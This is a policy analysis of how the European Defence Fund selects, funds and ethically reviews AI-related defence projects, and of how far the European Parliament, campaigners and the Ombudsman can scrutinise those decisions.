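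The amendment also deletes a sentence that barred the Commission from delegating project selection to outside bodies. According to the recitals, the Fund's award rules will apply whoever runs the procedure. The amendment keeps the committee's vote on awards, so the change affects who scores the proposals more than who can refuse an award.

### One AI topic from call to project

The 2025 programme included a competition to build dialogue systems for armed forces. These programs answer questions in ordinary language. The call had a budget of €27 million, according to Welcomeurope's grant listing *European Defence Fund*. The call text, which the grants portal FASI reproduces, lists intelligence, strategic planning, tactical operations and equipment support as possible uses. It includes a warning that the technology still presents false information as fact, and the competition was for systems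 adapted to defence needs.

Unusually, the topic has several consortia develop rival systems while a separate consortium, selected under its own topic, sets up a common testing environment for all of them. A company therefore cannot rely only on a test that it designed itself. Under such an arrangement, the engineers who built the tank recogniser would not choose the tanks and lorries for its test. The test could still be unrealistic. Officers using a dialogue system under fire may phrase questions badly or have no time to check an answer, and the testers could leave out such conditions. But the topic shows that the Commission and the governments can build outside testing into an AI project without changing the law.

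Access to the results is limited. Under Articles 2 and 20 of the EDF Regulation, each research project can produce a special report describing its tests. National authorities may read it only for purposes connected with their armed forces, security services or intelligence services. Article 20 also gives EU institutions access to research results for monitoring EU policies. As an EU institution, Parliament could argue that this includes test results, though it would have to justify each request.

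The public learns much less. The European Commission's factsheet *EDF 2025 Call Results* mentions close to €27 million for "privacy-preserving human-AI dialogue systems". It does not name the winning consortia or give the number of errors the Commission would tolerate. Separate factsheets cover individual projects.

Descriptions of other AI projects are equally thin. The April 2026 press release, reproduced as Kurzy.cz's *Commission to invest €1.07 billion in 57 defence projects*, says that STRATUS, a project with a Ukrainian subcontractor, will develop an AI-powered cyber defence system for drone swarms. It does not say whether the software may redirect a drone without an operator's approval. It describes another project, AETHER, as work on propulsion and heat management, while the results factsheet describes AETHER as a new uncrewed aircraft that combines "endurance, autonomy, and stealth".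 A member of Parliament who read only the press release would not know that autonomy was an aim.

### How much money, and how much of it for AI

The Fund's legal budget is €9.453 billion, including an increase of about €1.5 billion made in 2024. Many sources put it at about €8 billion because they leave out the increase, which the law reserves for a wider EU scheme for strategic technologies. According to Clapp, this money was for a separate defence industry programme, not for more projects under the Fund. The Commission's April 2026 press release puts the budget at €7.3 billion without explaining the lower figure.

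Totals for money already spent also differ, because some count awards and others count commitments. The five rounds from 2021 to 2025 awarded about €5 billion, with €3.4 billion for development and €1.6 billion for research. The Brussels Times' *EU amends defence funding processes, sets stage for Ukraine’s involvement* gives a figure of almost €6.5 billion for commitments, which is close to the €5.4 billion that the Commission had committed by March 2025 plus €1 billion for the 2026 programme.

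For the 2025 round, the Commission announced 57 projects and €1.07 billion. The same press release lists €675 million for 32 development projects and €332 million for 25 research projects, which add up to €1.007 billion. The larger figure may be the €1.065 billion available for the calls, rounded up. The Commission also chose two medical projects in a separate award decision, which may account for part of the gap.

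Competition for the money is growing quickly. The Commission selected 54 of 238 proposals in the 2023 calls (about 23 percent) and 57 of 410 in 2025 (14 percent). The 2026 calls, the first open to Ukrainian organisations, attracted 612 proposals for €1.006 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls* (2026). If the Commission again funds about 57 projects, about 9 percent of proposals will succeed, and the choice of criteria and of the experts who apply them will matter more.

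The Commission did not give a share for AI when it announced the 2025 results. The call for dialogue systems, the only part labelled as AI, accounts for less than 3 percent of the money. If Brunet is right that most projects probably use AI somewhere, projects with some AI could account for most of the Fund. The true share of spending lies between these extremes, and the programme's categories do not help to find it. For 2026, the European Commission's *EDF Calls for Proposals 2026* lists a "cognitive" electronic warfare system with "intelligent" signal analysis under sensors, in a group of topics worth €44 million. The European Commission (2025) also announced a new AI challenge on awareness of the tactical situation, which is easier to identify as AI spending.

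### What Parliament can do at each step

| Step | Who decides | What Parliament can do |
|---|---|---|
| Military priorities | Defence ministries | Put questions and make recommendations |
| Draft work programme | Commission, with the programme committee | Read the draft, question officials, object that it exceeds the Commission's powers |
| Vote on the programme | Programme committee | Nothing; it has no seat |
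| Scoring of proposals | Commission, with independent experts | Nothing |
| Award decision | Commission, after a second committee vote | Object that it exceeds the Commission's powers |
| Report on progress | Commission | Debate the report; veto changes to the indicators |
| Yearly EU budget | Parliament and Council | Amend the amounts |

The 2011 regulation requires the Commission to give Parliament draft implementing acts when it sends them to the committee. Parliament may then object that a draft exceeds the powers that the law gives the Commission. The Commission must review the draft and announce whether it will keep, amend or withdraw it, but it is free to keep it. If a topic asked for a sentry gun that fires at people with no link to an operator, Parliament could object that Article 10(6) bans funding such a weapon. If the topic asked for software that ranks people as targets for an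 officer to approve, Parliament could not object on this ground, even if members thought the topic unwise, because it would probably be lawful.

European Parliament committees such as SEDE and ITRE can invite the commissioner or officials to a hearing at any point in the cycle. A hearing can bring a topic to public attention, and officials may change a draft to avoid embarrassment. Hearings work best before the member states' committee votes, but the topics are still confidential then, so MEPs who want to discuss a particular AI requirement in public may have to wait until it is too late to change it.

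The budget vote has legal force but is imprecise. Members who object to one €27 million topic could seek to cut the year's research total, but the Commission and the committee would decide which projects lose money. Parliament could also ask the Council to agree to hold part of the money in reserve until the Commission meets a condition, such as reporting on how it tests AI systems. This could influence how the Fund is run without stopping it.

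### What the Fund counts as progress

Article 28 requires the Commission to report to Parliament and the Council every year on the Fund's progress. The Annex to the EDF Regulation lists the indicators for this:

- **Participants:** the number of organisations, by size, type and country, and the share of recipients new to defence research.
- **Projects:** their number and value, and the share of contracts that goes to smaller firms.
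- **Patents:** the number of new patents, and how they are spread across countries and types of company.
- **Military needs:** the number and value of projects that address shortfalls in the Capability Development Plan.
- **Continuity:** whether projects build on results that the EU has already funded.
- **Jobs:** the number of research and development employees that the Fund supports in each country.

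None of the indicators measures safety. If two consortia each developed a tank recogniser with the same number of partners, patents and employees, their yearly figures would be identical even if one tested it on a hundred lorries and the other on ten thousand civilian vehicles in realistic traffic. Since late 2026 the Fund has also been able to pay for tests in Ukraine, retroactively from January 2025, and according to the recitals these are expected to take place under realistic conditions. Such tests could improve the evidence about how a system behaves in war, but the indicators would not measure the improvement.

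The Annex leaves out safety because its indicators track the Fund's industrial and military objectives, so the figures Parliament regularly receives cannot show that a system was badly tested. The Commission can change the indicators by a delegated act. Under Article 33, such an act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within two months, a period that either can extend by two more. Delegated acts are the only Commission decisions under the EDF Regulation that Parliament can block outright. But Parliament cannot draft a safety indicator itself and has to wait for the Commission to propose a change.

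### Government control and untraceable votes

The best argument for the system is that elected governments control both decisions. The Commission cannot adopt a topic or a grant in the ordinary committee without support from most governments, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. National officials also know which equipment their armies need, and their ministers answer to national parliaments. On this view, the committee already provides a democratic check through national governments, and a further vote in the European Parliament would add delay without adding legitimacy.

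This argument is convincing about the Commission's power but less so about accountability to voters. The Commission publishes the results of committee votes, but under its standard rules of procedure the summary record does not give individual countries' positions. If 24 countries approved a topic on autonomous targeting and three abstained, a voter in Austria could not tell from the record how Austria voted. The Austrian government could tell its parliament, but the EDF Regulation does not require it to. A national parliament therefore has to know that a vote is coming or ask about it afterwards, and the confidential drafts and frequent amendments make both harder.

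Secrecy is easier to justify for awards than for topics. Awards involve companies' commercial secrets and sometimes classified designs, and a government that votes against a foreign firm may not want to say so. The Commission already publishes the topics soon after adopting them. Naming the countries that supported a topic might reveal something about their military priorities, but little about a weapon that nobody has yet designed. Publishing votes on work programmes would therefore do governments little harm and would let national parliaments question ministers about particular choices.

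Clapp notes that Parliament has long asked for stronger oversight of the Fund and for faster, more flexible procedures. The 2026 amendment made the procedures more flexible but added no new duty to publish how governments vote. Work programmes that cover several years will also give national parliaments fewer occasions to ask their governments about those votes.

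## The ethics review of European Defence Fund proposals

Because the award criteria leave out safety and human control, the ethics review is the main point at which anyone asks a consortium how its AI will behave. The review happens before the Commission signs a grant. Article 7 of the EDF Regulation, which obliges projects to respect the law and ethical principles, sets out the steps but does not mention AI. The detailed questions come from the Commission's guide for applicants.

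### From self-assessment to signature

The consortium first reviews its own proposal. From a checklist of nine subjects, such as personal data, AI and work with human volunteers, it declares which ones the project touches. It then explains each issue and how it will deal with it. These instructions come from the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), a guide for applicants to several EU programmes.

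Commission staff then screen the proposal with the help of independent experts. They work from the self-assessment and look for serious ethical issues, including in the conditions under which the work will take place. According to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025), screening has three possible results. "Ethics clearance" lets the proposal go ahead, and "conditional ethics clearance" does so with conditions attached. "No ethics clearance" at this stage sends the proposal to a fuller ethics assessment rather than rejecting it. The Commission also carries out that assessment with independent experts.

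Article 7 requires this assessment only "where appropriate" and does not describe how it differs from screening. The Commission must write into the grant agreement the conditions under which a consortium may carry out ethically sensitive work. It must reject a proposal that it considers ethically unacceptable, but the law does not define that term. Before the relevant work starts, the participants must also obtain any approvals that national or local ethics committees and data protection authorities require, and they must show these to the Commission on request.

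The article gives Parliament no part in these decisions. The programme committee can block an award afterwards, but it does not vote on the ethics review.

### The questions on AI

When the European Commission published the first version of its guide in March 2021, the AI section contained no questions on weapons. The second version, in July 2021, added them for the Fund. A consortium that uses AI now has to answer these questions, here in summary:

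- How will users learn what the system can do, where it fails and how it reaches its decisions? How will the developers avoid bias, protect fundamental rights and reduce risks?
- Could the system discriminate against people, for example because of their ethnic origin or religion?
- If the system replaces or influences human decisions, how will people keep meaningful control over the most important parts of them?
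- If the project uses AI in a weapon system, which of the weapon's functions are automated or autonomous?
- Could those functions make the weapon indiscriminate, meaning unable to distinguish military targets from civilians?
- Does the design allow an autonomous mode for self-protection, and can the system then reliably tell threats from everything else?

For each of the three weapon questions, the consortium must justify the need for the function and explain how people "will maintain meaningful control". This goes further than the funding ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which requires only that such control be possible. But the guide sets no minimum level of control. It accepts a person who approves each step, a person in overall command, or a person who watches and can step in, so a drone that attacks unless somebody objects would have a recognised form of oversight.

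Under the guide, a consortium at an early stage that cannot yet identify the risks of its AI may describe a procedure for finding and addressing them later, or explain why it needs none. This is reasonable for basic research, where nobody knows what the software will do, but it also allows the Commission to clear a project before anyone has described its main risk.

Other instructions are loosely drafted. For the question about indiscriminate effects, the consortium must describe the "automated navigation" and its ability to discriminate between targets. Navigation and target recognition are usually separate functions, and a drone can be good at one and poor at the other. The guide states the ban on autonomous weapons but includes no question about it. Belgium's science policy office, BELSPO, includes one on a form for its own defence research programme, where applicants must say whether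 a lethal autonomous weapon allows for meaningful human control. An auditor could more easily hold an applicant to a plain yes than to a page of explanation.

The Commission has two guidance notes on the laws of war, dated November 2021 and November 2023, which it released only after campaigners appealed. Brunet found that they contain little more than a list of treaties and references. If so, reviewers have no official benchmark for deciding, for example, how many civilian vehicles a recognition system may wrongly flag.

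### A reconnaissance drone on the form

Suppose a consortium applies for a grant to develop an unarmed reconnaissance drone. The drone searches a district without a pilot, labels the vehicles it sees as military or civilian, and sends the positions of the military ones to an artillery unit, where an officer decides whether to fire. The consortium first has to decide whether this is AI "in a weapon system". Since the drone carries no weapon, it could answer no and skip the three weapon questions, even though a labelling error could direct shells at a civilian lorry. A careful consortium would answer yes, because the guns fire at what the drone reports. Its answers might look like this:

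| Subject | The consortium's answer | What a reviewer can test from the file | What the reviewer must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous functions | Flying, searching, labelling vehicles and reporting positions | Whether the list matches the technical description, work plan and budget | That the engineers will not automate more later |
| Indiscriminate effects | None, since the software will wrongly flag only 1 percent of civilian vehicles | What that rate would mean in a district with 10 tanks and 10,000 civilian vehicles | That the finished software will reach this rate outside the test range |
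| Self-protection | The drone changes course when a radar tracks it, and cannot fire | Whether the design includes a weapon or a jammer | That the drone will recognise a hostile radar |
| Meaningful control | An officer checks a picture of each vehicle before the guns fire | Whether the drone sends pictures as well as positions, and how many each officer would receive | That officers will study the pictures in combat, and that the army will keep this step |
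| Bias in the data | The developers will use pictures from several countries and seasons | Whether the proposal names the sources and includes civilian vehicles | That the pictures resemble the places where the army will use the drone |

A reviewer can test more of the file than it may seem. For the second row, the reviewer can do the same sum as for the tank recogniser, which gives about 110 reports for at most ten tanks, and can ask for tests with a realistic mix of traffic. If all these reports reached one officer within an hour, the officer would have about 33 seconds for each, so the answer on meaningful control would also need more work. These calculations require an error rate but no secret data. The guide requires a description of the system's ability to discriminate between targets, but does not require that description to include a number.

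No reviewer could test the entries in the last column when the consortium applies, because the drone does not exist yet. Most of them could be tested on a prototype two years later, and the rest once the army starts training with the drone.

### Checks after signature

Article 7 provides for almost no checks after the grant agreement because the negotiators dropped those the Commission had proposed. The law also doesn't let the Commission reject a project on ethical grounds after approving it, a power that the Greens and the Social Democrats sought in December 2018, according to Agence Europe's *European Defence Fund, European Parliament ready for negotiations with Council*.

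The contract fills part of this gap. The self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement, so its promises can bind the consortium, and the Commission can verify them through ethics checks, reviews or audits. Under the guide, participants should also contact the Commission immediately if an unexpected ethical issue arises. Suppose that in the second year the drone's engineers linked it directly to the guns and left out the officer. They would be breaking a promise in their contract, provided that the self-assessment had described the officer's role precisely. If it had said only that "humans remain in control", the Commission would have much less to enforce. Consortia therefore have a reason to write vague answers, and a reviewer who insists on precise ones makes later enforcement much easier.

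The project officer, who follows the consortium's reports and demonstrations, is best placed to notice the change. For the 2023 calls, each Commission project officer handled an average of seven projects worth a combined €51 million or so. The Commission runs 133 of the Fund's projects itself. Another 29 are run on its behalf by the European Defence Agency and OCCAR, an organisation through which European governments manage joint arms programmes.

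European Commission project officers cannot always read the results of classified EDF projects. Under Article 27 of the EDF Regulation, the countries where the participants are based may set the security rules for a project's classified information. The same article protects the Commission's access to the information it needs to carry out the project. The Commission acknowledges that it has nevertheless accepted security rules that do not give it access to project documents and results by default, and its officers call this a considerable challenge. The Commission could therefore set a condition on testing a drone and then be unable to read the test report.

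Governments can appoint a project manager, usually from the authority that will buy the equipment, and the Commission must consult this person about progress before it pays. Project managers know the technology and may see documents that the Commission cannot. However, the interim evaluation describes their tasks as poorly defined and sometimes poorly understood by governments. Article 25, which requires this consultation, mentions progress but not ethics.

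An ethics adviser would come closest to continuous supervision. The Commission recommends one for projects with significant ethical issues and can make the appointment a condition of the grant. The adviser must be independent of the project and the institutions running it, and reports regularly to the Commission and the consortium. Brunet looked at six of the largest projects from the 2021 call and concluded that all but the medical project raised issues serious enough for an adviser. He found no guarantee that any of the five had one.

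### The people who review the proposals

The ethics experts are separate from those who score the technical quality of proposals, but the Commission recruits both through calls addressed to public bodies, research institutions and the defence industry. Article 26 does not list humanitarian organisations among the addressees, though in practice the call is open to anyone with suitable experience and a security clearance. Under Article 7, the ethics reviewers must come from varied backgrounds and many countries, and must include people with recognised expertise in defence ethics.

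An expert's security clearance must cover information classified as EU Confidential, the second-lowest of the EU's four levels. A specialist in the laws of war who has never needed a clearance cannot serve until a government grants one. Project officers complained during the interim evaluation that the rule also excludes useful people such as former military staff who now work freelance. The Commission also has too few experts from smaller member states. For the 2021 to 2023 calls, it signed 380 contracts with 223 people, who covered technical, ethical and financial questions.

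DG DEFIS, the European Commission's defence industry department, described how it chooses experts to review proposals in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. About 300 people had applied. Each applicant fills in a survey on expertise and possible conflicts of interest. Project officers then match candidates to proposals, comparing their CVs with the list of companies in each consortium. Experts who get a contract receive a briefing and, after seeing the proposals, must declare that they have no conflict. Members of the programme committee cannot serve, nor can Commission staff who left less than three years ago or representatives of industry groups. The Commission's evaluation rules require at least three experts for each proposal, all of different nationalities, and none may share the nationality of the project's coordinator.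 In the December 2024 *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts*, the Ombudsman nevertheless found that the checks rely largely on what the experts declare.

The Commission keeps the ethics experts' names secret, like those of the technical experts, although it normally publishes lists of the outside experts it pays. DG DEFIS argues that publication would expose the experts to pressure and reveal who has which specialist knowledge. Some topics attract so few proposals that an outsider could guess who had judged which. These reasons are strong for a sonar engineer but weaker for a lawyer or philosopher who reviews many kinds of proposals, since a list of ethics experts without their assignments would reveal little about any technology. Without such a list, nobody outside the Commission and the programme committee can tell whether any of the ethics experts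 comes from outside the defence world.

The ethics review appears to take little time. The Commission estimates that it spent €2.32 million on independent experts up to July 2024. Spread over the 514 proposals in the first three rounds, that is about €4,500 each for technical, ethical and financial advice together. The average consortium spent roughly €500,000 preparing its proposal, according to an estimate that the Commission treats with caution because it fits large projects best.

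### Six assessments and no reported rejection

According to an information box in the interim evaluation, 142 proposals from the 2021 to 2023 calls went through ethics screening, and the Commission made six fuller assessments. The box does not give the number of conditional clearances, the conditions attached to them or the outcome of the six assessments.

Even the figure of 142 is hard to interpret. Consortia submitted 514 proposals in those years, and the Commission selected 155 of them, according to the DG DEFIS slides published by SBRA. The Commission may screen only proposals that are likely to win, which would save the experts time. In that case, at least 13 winning proposals are missing from the count. Their consortia may have declared no ethical issues, or the Commission may have counted in some other way. Consortia also submitted 142 proposals in 2021 alone, so the figure may be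 a mistake. The Commission has told Parliament that all proposals to the Fund underwent an ethics review, which would be true of all 514 if a consortium's self-assessment counts as a review.

In 2023 Özlem Demirel, a member of the European Parliament from the Left group, asked whether the Commission had ever found a project ethically unacceptable and therefore changed, suspended or rejected it. According to Brunet, the Commission replied in April 2024 that it had not rejected any proposal with a conditional ethics approval. Few such rejections would be expected, because a conditional approval lets a project continue if it meets the conditions. The reply, as Brunet reports it, does not cover proposals that failed the screening, which are the ones at real risk of rejection.

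If the Commission had rejected no proposals on ethical grounds, one explanation would be that the proposals were ethically sound. Governments have already approved the topics, large defence companies employ lawyers who know the funding ban, and a consortium that has spent heavily on an application will avoid anything that could get it rejected. But the same incentive leads applicants to write reassuring answers, which a weak review would accept.

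The lack of rejections doesn't show which explanation is right. If five of the 142 screened proposals deserved rejection, a review that caught nine bad proposals in ten would miss all five only once in 100,000 times, while a review that caught one in ten would miss all five 59 percent of the time. If there were no bad proposals, neither review would reject any. The result therefore makes it very unlikely that a strong review faced several bad proposals, but it is consistent with either a weak review or a set of good proposals. The Commission could find out more by giving its experts a few invented proposals with serious flaws and counting how many they rejected.

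Ethics reviewers can also attach conditions, which might improve a bad proposal instead of rejecting it. The Commission confirmed to Parliament that EPIIC, the project on pilot interfaces, received ethical recommendations and conditions, and said that pilots would always supervise the uncrewed aircraft under their responsibility. Outsiders cannot tell whether the review improved the weapon system by requiring that supervision or the consortium had already planned it, because the Commission does not publish the results of individual screenings, as the European Ombudsman noted in *Ombudsman asks for more information on ethics rules* in December 2022.

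### The same steps in Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe, the EU's civilian research programme, uses the same guide and almost the same sequence of steps. The slides *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (2026) place its ethics checks on a timeline from the application to the end of the project.

| Stage | Horizon Europe | European Defence Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | All proposals | All proposals, with extra questions on weapons |
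| Technical judgement of the AI | Scientific experts assess its robustness | No such duty in the award criteria |
| Screening | Proposals on the main and reserve lists | 142 proposals from the 2021 to 2023 calls |
| Fuller assessment | Serious or complex cases | Serious cases, six from the same calls |
| Grant agreement | Self-assessment becomes binding; specific requirements only after a fuller assessment | Self-assessment becomes binding; conditions for ethically sensitive work |
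| During the project | Ethics checks and reviews are part of the procedure | Checks are possible under the contract, but the Commission may lack access to results |
| Names of experts | Published | Secret |

The second row shows the most important difference for AI. Karatzas (2022), a Commission official responsible for research ethics, explained that scientific experts in Horizon Europe had to judge the technical robustness of a proposed AI system as part of the excellence score. Robustness covers accuracy, reliability, safety, resistance to attack and reproducibility. The ethics experts then took this judgement into account, so a philosopher reviewing a civilian crop-monitoring drone could rely on an engineer's opinion of its error rate. The guide also requires applicants to the Fund to demonstrate robustness, but the EDF Regulation does not require the technical experts to assess it. The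 ethics experts may therefore have to judge on their own the claim that the reconnaissance drone wrongly flags only 1 percent of civilian vehicles.

Under the guide, only applicants to Horizon Europe, the civilian programme, must consider whether their AI could harm society or the environment, including through "plausible alternative uses". In serious cases they also need a human rights or algorithmic impact assessment. The question would be useful for the reconnaissance drone too, because a government could use it to follow protesters. The guide's general section on the misuse of results covers some of the same risks for all programmes, but it is not part of the AI checklist.

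The Fund is stricter than Horizon Europe at the contract stage. In Horizon Europe, officials flag ethical issues but write specific requirements only if the proposal has gone to a fuller assessment, according to *Ethics Assessment* (2023), a presentation by the Austrian research funding agency FFG. Article 7 of the Fund's regulation requires conditions in the grant agreement for any activity that raises ethically sensitive issues, so a conditional clearance at the screening stage can already lead to binding terms.

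Rejections are also hard to find in the civilian figures, which cover only signed projects. FFG reports that 89.71 percent of signed Horizon Europe projects had full ethics clearance and 10.19 percent had conditional clearance. If the Commission published the same figures for the Fund, Parliament could compare them with this benchmark of about one conditional clearance in ten. A much lower rate for weapons research than for civilian research would need an explanation.

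### Strict rules or box-ticking

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission described its safeguards against conflicts of interest among the Fund's experts as more stringent than its usual practice. The rules on nationality, for example, go beyond what the EDF Regulation requires, and DG DEFIS presents the extra safeguards as compensation for keeping the experts' names secret. These safeguards make reviewers less likely to favour a particular company, but they do not make the ethics test more demanding, because an impartial expert can still only judge what the file contains.

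The questions put to applicants are better evidence that the review is strict. The Commission asks about weapons, requires an explanation of human control and must reject unacceptable proposals. Turek notes that the principles behind the review, such as meaningful human control, traceability and accountability, resemble the duties that states are discussing for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Smaller companies also told the Commission that ethics screening and assessment had brought unexpected expenses, which suggests that the review requires more than a signature.

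Brunet calls the self-assessments "a box-ticking exercise" and adds that outside reviewers can hardly reach a different view of a project if all they have is the applicant's description. *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*, a 2024 request for documents by the European Network Against Arms Trade, which worked with him, makes a related complaint about excessive reliance on applicants' statements.

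The phrase fits consortia that answer no on the AI checklist much better than those that answer yes, since each yes requires a written explanation and often a risk assessment. The developers of the reconnaissance drone could avoid three questions by deciding that a drone without a gun is not part of a weapon system. A reviewer could challenge that answer, but would first have to notice it among the technical documents. The Commission could reduce this weakness with little effort by requiring a short written reason for each no.

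Brunet wants independent non-military experts and civilian ethics committees to examine all AI systems in the Fund. This would widen the range of views, but the new reviewers would have the same problem judging a drone that nobody has built. They would also need security clearances, which governments grant. It would be more useful to add error rates measured in tests that the developers did not design, as in the Fund's own competition for dialogue systems. The Commission could make such a test a condition of the grant and pay the next instalment only after an expert with access to the results had compared them with the self-assessment.

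## What MEPs, campaigners and the Ombudsman could find out

Outsiders have to ask the Commission to find out whether a consortium has kept the promises in its self-assessment. Since 2020, campaigners have requested documents under the EU's access to documents law, MEPs have asked parliamentary questions, and the European Ombudsman has conducted inquiries in which her staff could inspect confidential files.

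### Questions about six projects

On 13 December 2023 Marc Botenga, a Belgian member of the Left group, put written questions to the Commission about six projects from the Fund's 2021 call. Özlem Demirel joined him on four of them. Together the six projects had €396.7 million in EU money, 34 percent of that call's budget. Brunet, who reprints the questions and answers in full, chose the projects as a sample because they were large and covered very different technologies.

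The format leaves little room for technical detail. The European Parliament's *Criteria for questions for written answer under Rules 144, 146 and 147* (2025) allow at most 200 words and three sub-questions. Botenga also used six of the twenty questions a member may ask in three months. Thierry Breton, then internal market commissioner, answered all six on 5 April 2024.

| Project | EU money | What the MEPs asked about AI | What Breton answered |
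|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOUS2, armoured vehicles | €94.8 million | Which uses of AI the project planned | It will consider AI for control systems and threat assessment |
| EPIIC, fighter cockpits | €75 million | Which tasks the system would perform automatically and which the pilot would control | Pilots will always supervise; no list of tasks |
| EICACS, collaborative air combat | €74.8 million | Five technical requirements for on-board AI, and the rules for validating it | The project is developing guidance; no requirements listed |
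| EPC, a patrol ship | €60 million | Whether the ship would use AI, and for what | Almost the same answer as for FAMOUS2 |
| COUNTERACT, medical treatments | €49.1 million | Nothing | – |
| EuroHAPS, high-altitude surveillance | €43 million | Whether target classification would use AI, and how often it would fail | No AI planned; no failure rate |

The EPIIC project covers cockpits from which a pilot may also direct uncrewed aircraft. Breton wrote that "pilots always supervise all manned and unmanned platforms under their responsibility". "Supervise" could describe a pilot who approves every shot or one who only steps in if something looks wrong, and the Commission's guide for applicants allows both. The MEPs had asked for the division of tasks because it would have shown which kind of supervision the consortium was building in. Breton added that the Commission monitors the ethical conditions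 in the grant agreement, but he did not describe them.

Breton wrote that EICACS develops "guidance on processes and methods" for building, validating and qualifying AI, including "safety-critical" functions. This was the most informative of the six answers. In 2024 the companies and institutes receiving the grant were therefore still writing guidance by which air forces may later judge AI in combat aircraft, so Botenga's request for the validation rules was partly premature. Breton added that the project applies the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a self-assessment checklist, and will consider civilian standards. He did not say who outside the consortium would approve the guidance.

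Breton's clearest reply was on EuroHAPS, which he said plans no work with AI or machine learning. But he did not answer Botenga's question about the expected failure rate of the module that classifies targets, even though software can mistake a lorry for a tank without using machine learning.

Brunet calls the answers "indefinite and insufficient" and thinks they show a wish to hide the projects' real purpose. The answers about the patrol ship may have been vague for a more innocent reason, since the grant paid only for studies and an initial design, and the engineers may not have decided on any use of AI. This would not explain the vague answers about EPIIC, because the Commission had already written ethical conditions into a signed contract and could have summarised them.

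The European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT) announced Brunet's report in *Opacity and ethical shortfalls in first EDF projects* (2025), which mentions a lack of control in the use of uncrewed systems with AI. Breton's answers show only that two MEPs could not find out how much control pilots or operators will have.

### Sixteen weeks instead of six

The rules of procedure of the European Parliament (2023) set a general deadline of six weeks for written answers, counted from the day Parliament forwards the question. Botenga and Demirel waited a little over sixteen weeks from the day they submitted theirs. Demirel's separate question about the ethics review, dated 13 June 2023, was answered on the same day in April 2024 as the joint question, after almost ten months.

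Parliament has no strong remedy for such delays. When an answer is late, the responsible committee may put the question on the agenda of its next meeting, which lets members complain in public. An MEP who gets a poor answer cannot easily ask again, because for six months Parliament's staff send back the old answer to any similar question unless the President makes an exception. The complaint comes from the right as well as the left. In May 2025 a Polish conservative, Piotr Müller, gathered more than seventy MEPs who objected to late and "increasingly poor" answers, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary questions to European Commission are not "a bureaucratic formality"* (2025).

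After a long wait, Demirel received Breton's explanation for the lack of rejections. He wrote that the consortia with conditional ethics clearance had met their conditions while preparing their grant agreements. Because Demirel did not know the conditions, she could not tell whether the consortia had changed a weapon's design or only their paperwork.

She had also asked what steps the Commission takes to ensure compliance with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Breton answered that the Commission ensures compliance but described no steps. The Commission is not a party to the protocol, so an MEP who wants to know whether anyone has reviewed a particular EU-funded weapon would have to find out which governments intend to use it and ask them.

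### A request for the ethics documents

On 28 May 2024, ENAAT also asked DG DEFIS for all documents on how officials had reviewed the 101 projects from the 2021 and 2022 rounds for compliance with the law and ethical principles, and on the review procedure itself. Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents, gives the Commission 15 working days to reply and allows one extension of the same length.

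DG DEFIS answered on 24 June that the request in effect concerned four documents. One, the guide for applicants, was already available to download. The other three were the Fund's evaluation methodology and two guidance notes on the laws of war. DG DEFIS refused to release them, saying that they contained opinions for internal use and that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making.

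ENAAT appealed the next day, arguing that the public has an overriding interest in knowing that the EU develops weapons in line with international law, especially when new technologies could harm civilians. The Commission's Secretariat-General, the central administrative department that handles such appeals, accepted the argument on 1 August and obliged DG DEFIS to release all three documents.

The process took 65 days, and the Commission extended its deadline at both stages. Brunet found little more than lists of treaties in the notes and says they lack the minimum requirements for a proper ethical assessment. He had an interest in finding them inadequate, but if he is right, it is hard to see what harm DG DEFIS expected from publishing them.

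The reversal was a limited victory because none of the released documents was about a specific project. ENAAT had asked for the review files of 101 projects, but DG DEFIS had interpreted this as a request for four general texts. At least one project document on ethics existed, since Breton had told Parliament seven weeks earlier that EPIIC's grant agreement contained ethical conditions. But ENAAT's appeal asked only for the three documents that DG DEFIS had identified and refused to release, so the Secretariat-General never had to decide whether the public may see the ethics conditions for any individual project.

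### What the Commission recorded before 2021

Campaigners had asked for project files once before, under the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, one of the Fund's two forerunners. In May 2020 the Belgian peace group Vredesactie requested all documents on whether the programme's projects complied with international law, a condition for funding. The Commission identified applications, its own assessments and experts' reports on 40 proposals, and in September it refused to release any of them.

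Vredesactie complained to the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, whose staff inspected a sample of the files. Her *Decision in case 1839/2020/OAM* (March 2021) upheld the refusal because the proposals contained detailed information on defence technology. It also revealed that on legality the campaigners would have found only an X in a cell for each project, where an official had recorded that it complied with international law. Officials did not write down their reasons when the result was positive.

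O'Reilly considered proposing that the Commission release the crosses but decided this would be pointless, because everyone already knew the Commission regarded the projects as lawful. She found no maladministration but called the lack of a detailed assessment a cause for some concern. She urged the Commission to set up a proper procedure for the new Fund and to be as open as possible about its results.

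The Commission's refusal was legally sound, but it mainly hid a lack of written reasoning from Vredesactie. An outsider could not have learned this from the refusal letter, because the file would have been secret whether it held a thorough legal analysis or only a cross in a table cell. The Ombudsman found out because she had the power to inspect the file. The Fund's later ethics review includes written self-assessments and contract conditions, so it should leave a better record, but Demirel's and ENAAT's attempts did not make that record public.

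### The Ombudsman and the experts

O'Reilly next examined the experts who score proposals and review their ethics. The EDF Regulation keeps their names secret, so journalists and rival companies cannot check them for conflicts of interest, and the Commission has to do it alone. O'Reilly (2022) wrote to ask how it did so, and the reply came in late April 2023, about four weeks after her deadline. The European Ombudsman's *Closing note on the Strategic Initiative* records the Commission's argument that member states scrutinise the experts instead, through their security checks and the list that the programme committee sees each year. O'Reilly observed that the committee's scrutiny seems to be limited to security credentials. A security clearance does not show whether an expert owns shares in a company whose proposal is under review.

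She opened a formal inquiry, OI/5/2023/KR, in November 2023. The Commission's reply was again late, by almost ten weeks. The European Ombudsman published her decision on 9 December 2024, with figures that nobody outside the Commission had seen:

- Of about 300 candidates, 52 declared an actual or possible conflict of interest in the Commission's survey.
- After the experts had opened the proposals, the Commission found conflicts in four more cases in the 2021 round, two of them in the ethics review, and in four in the 2022 round.
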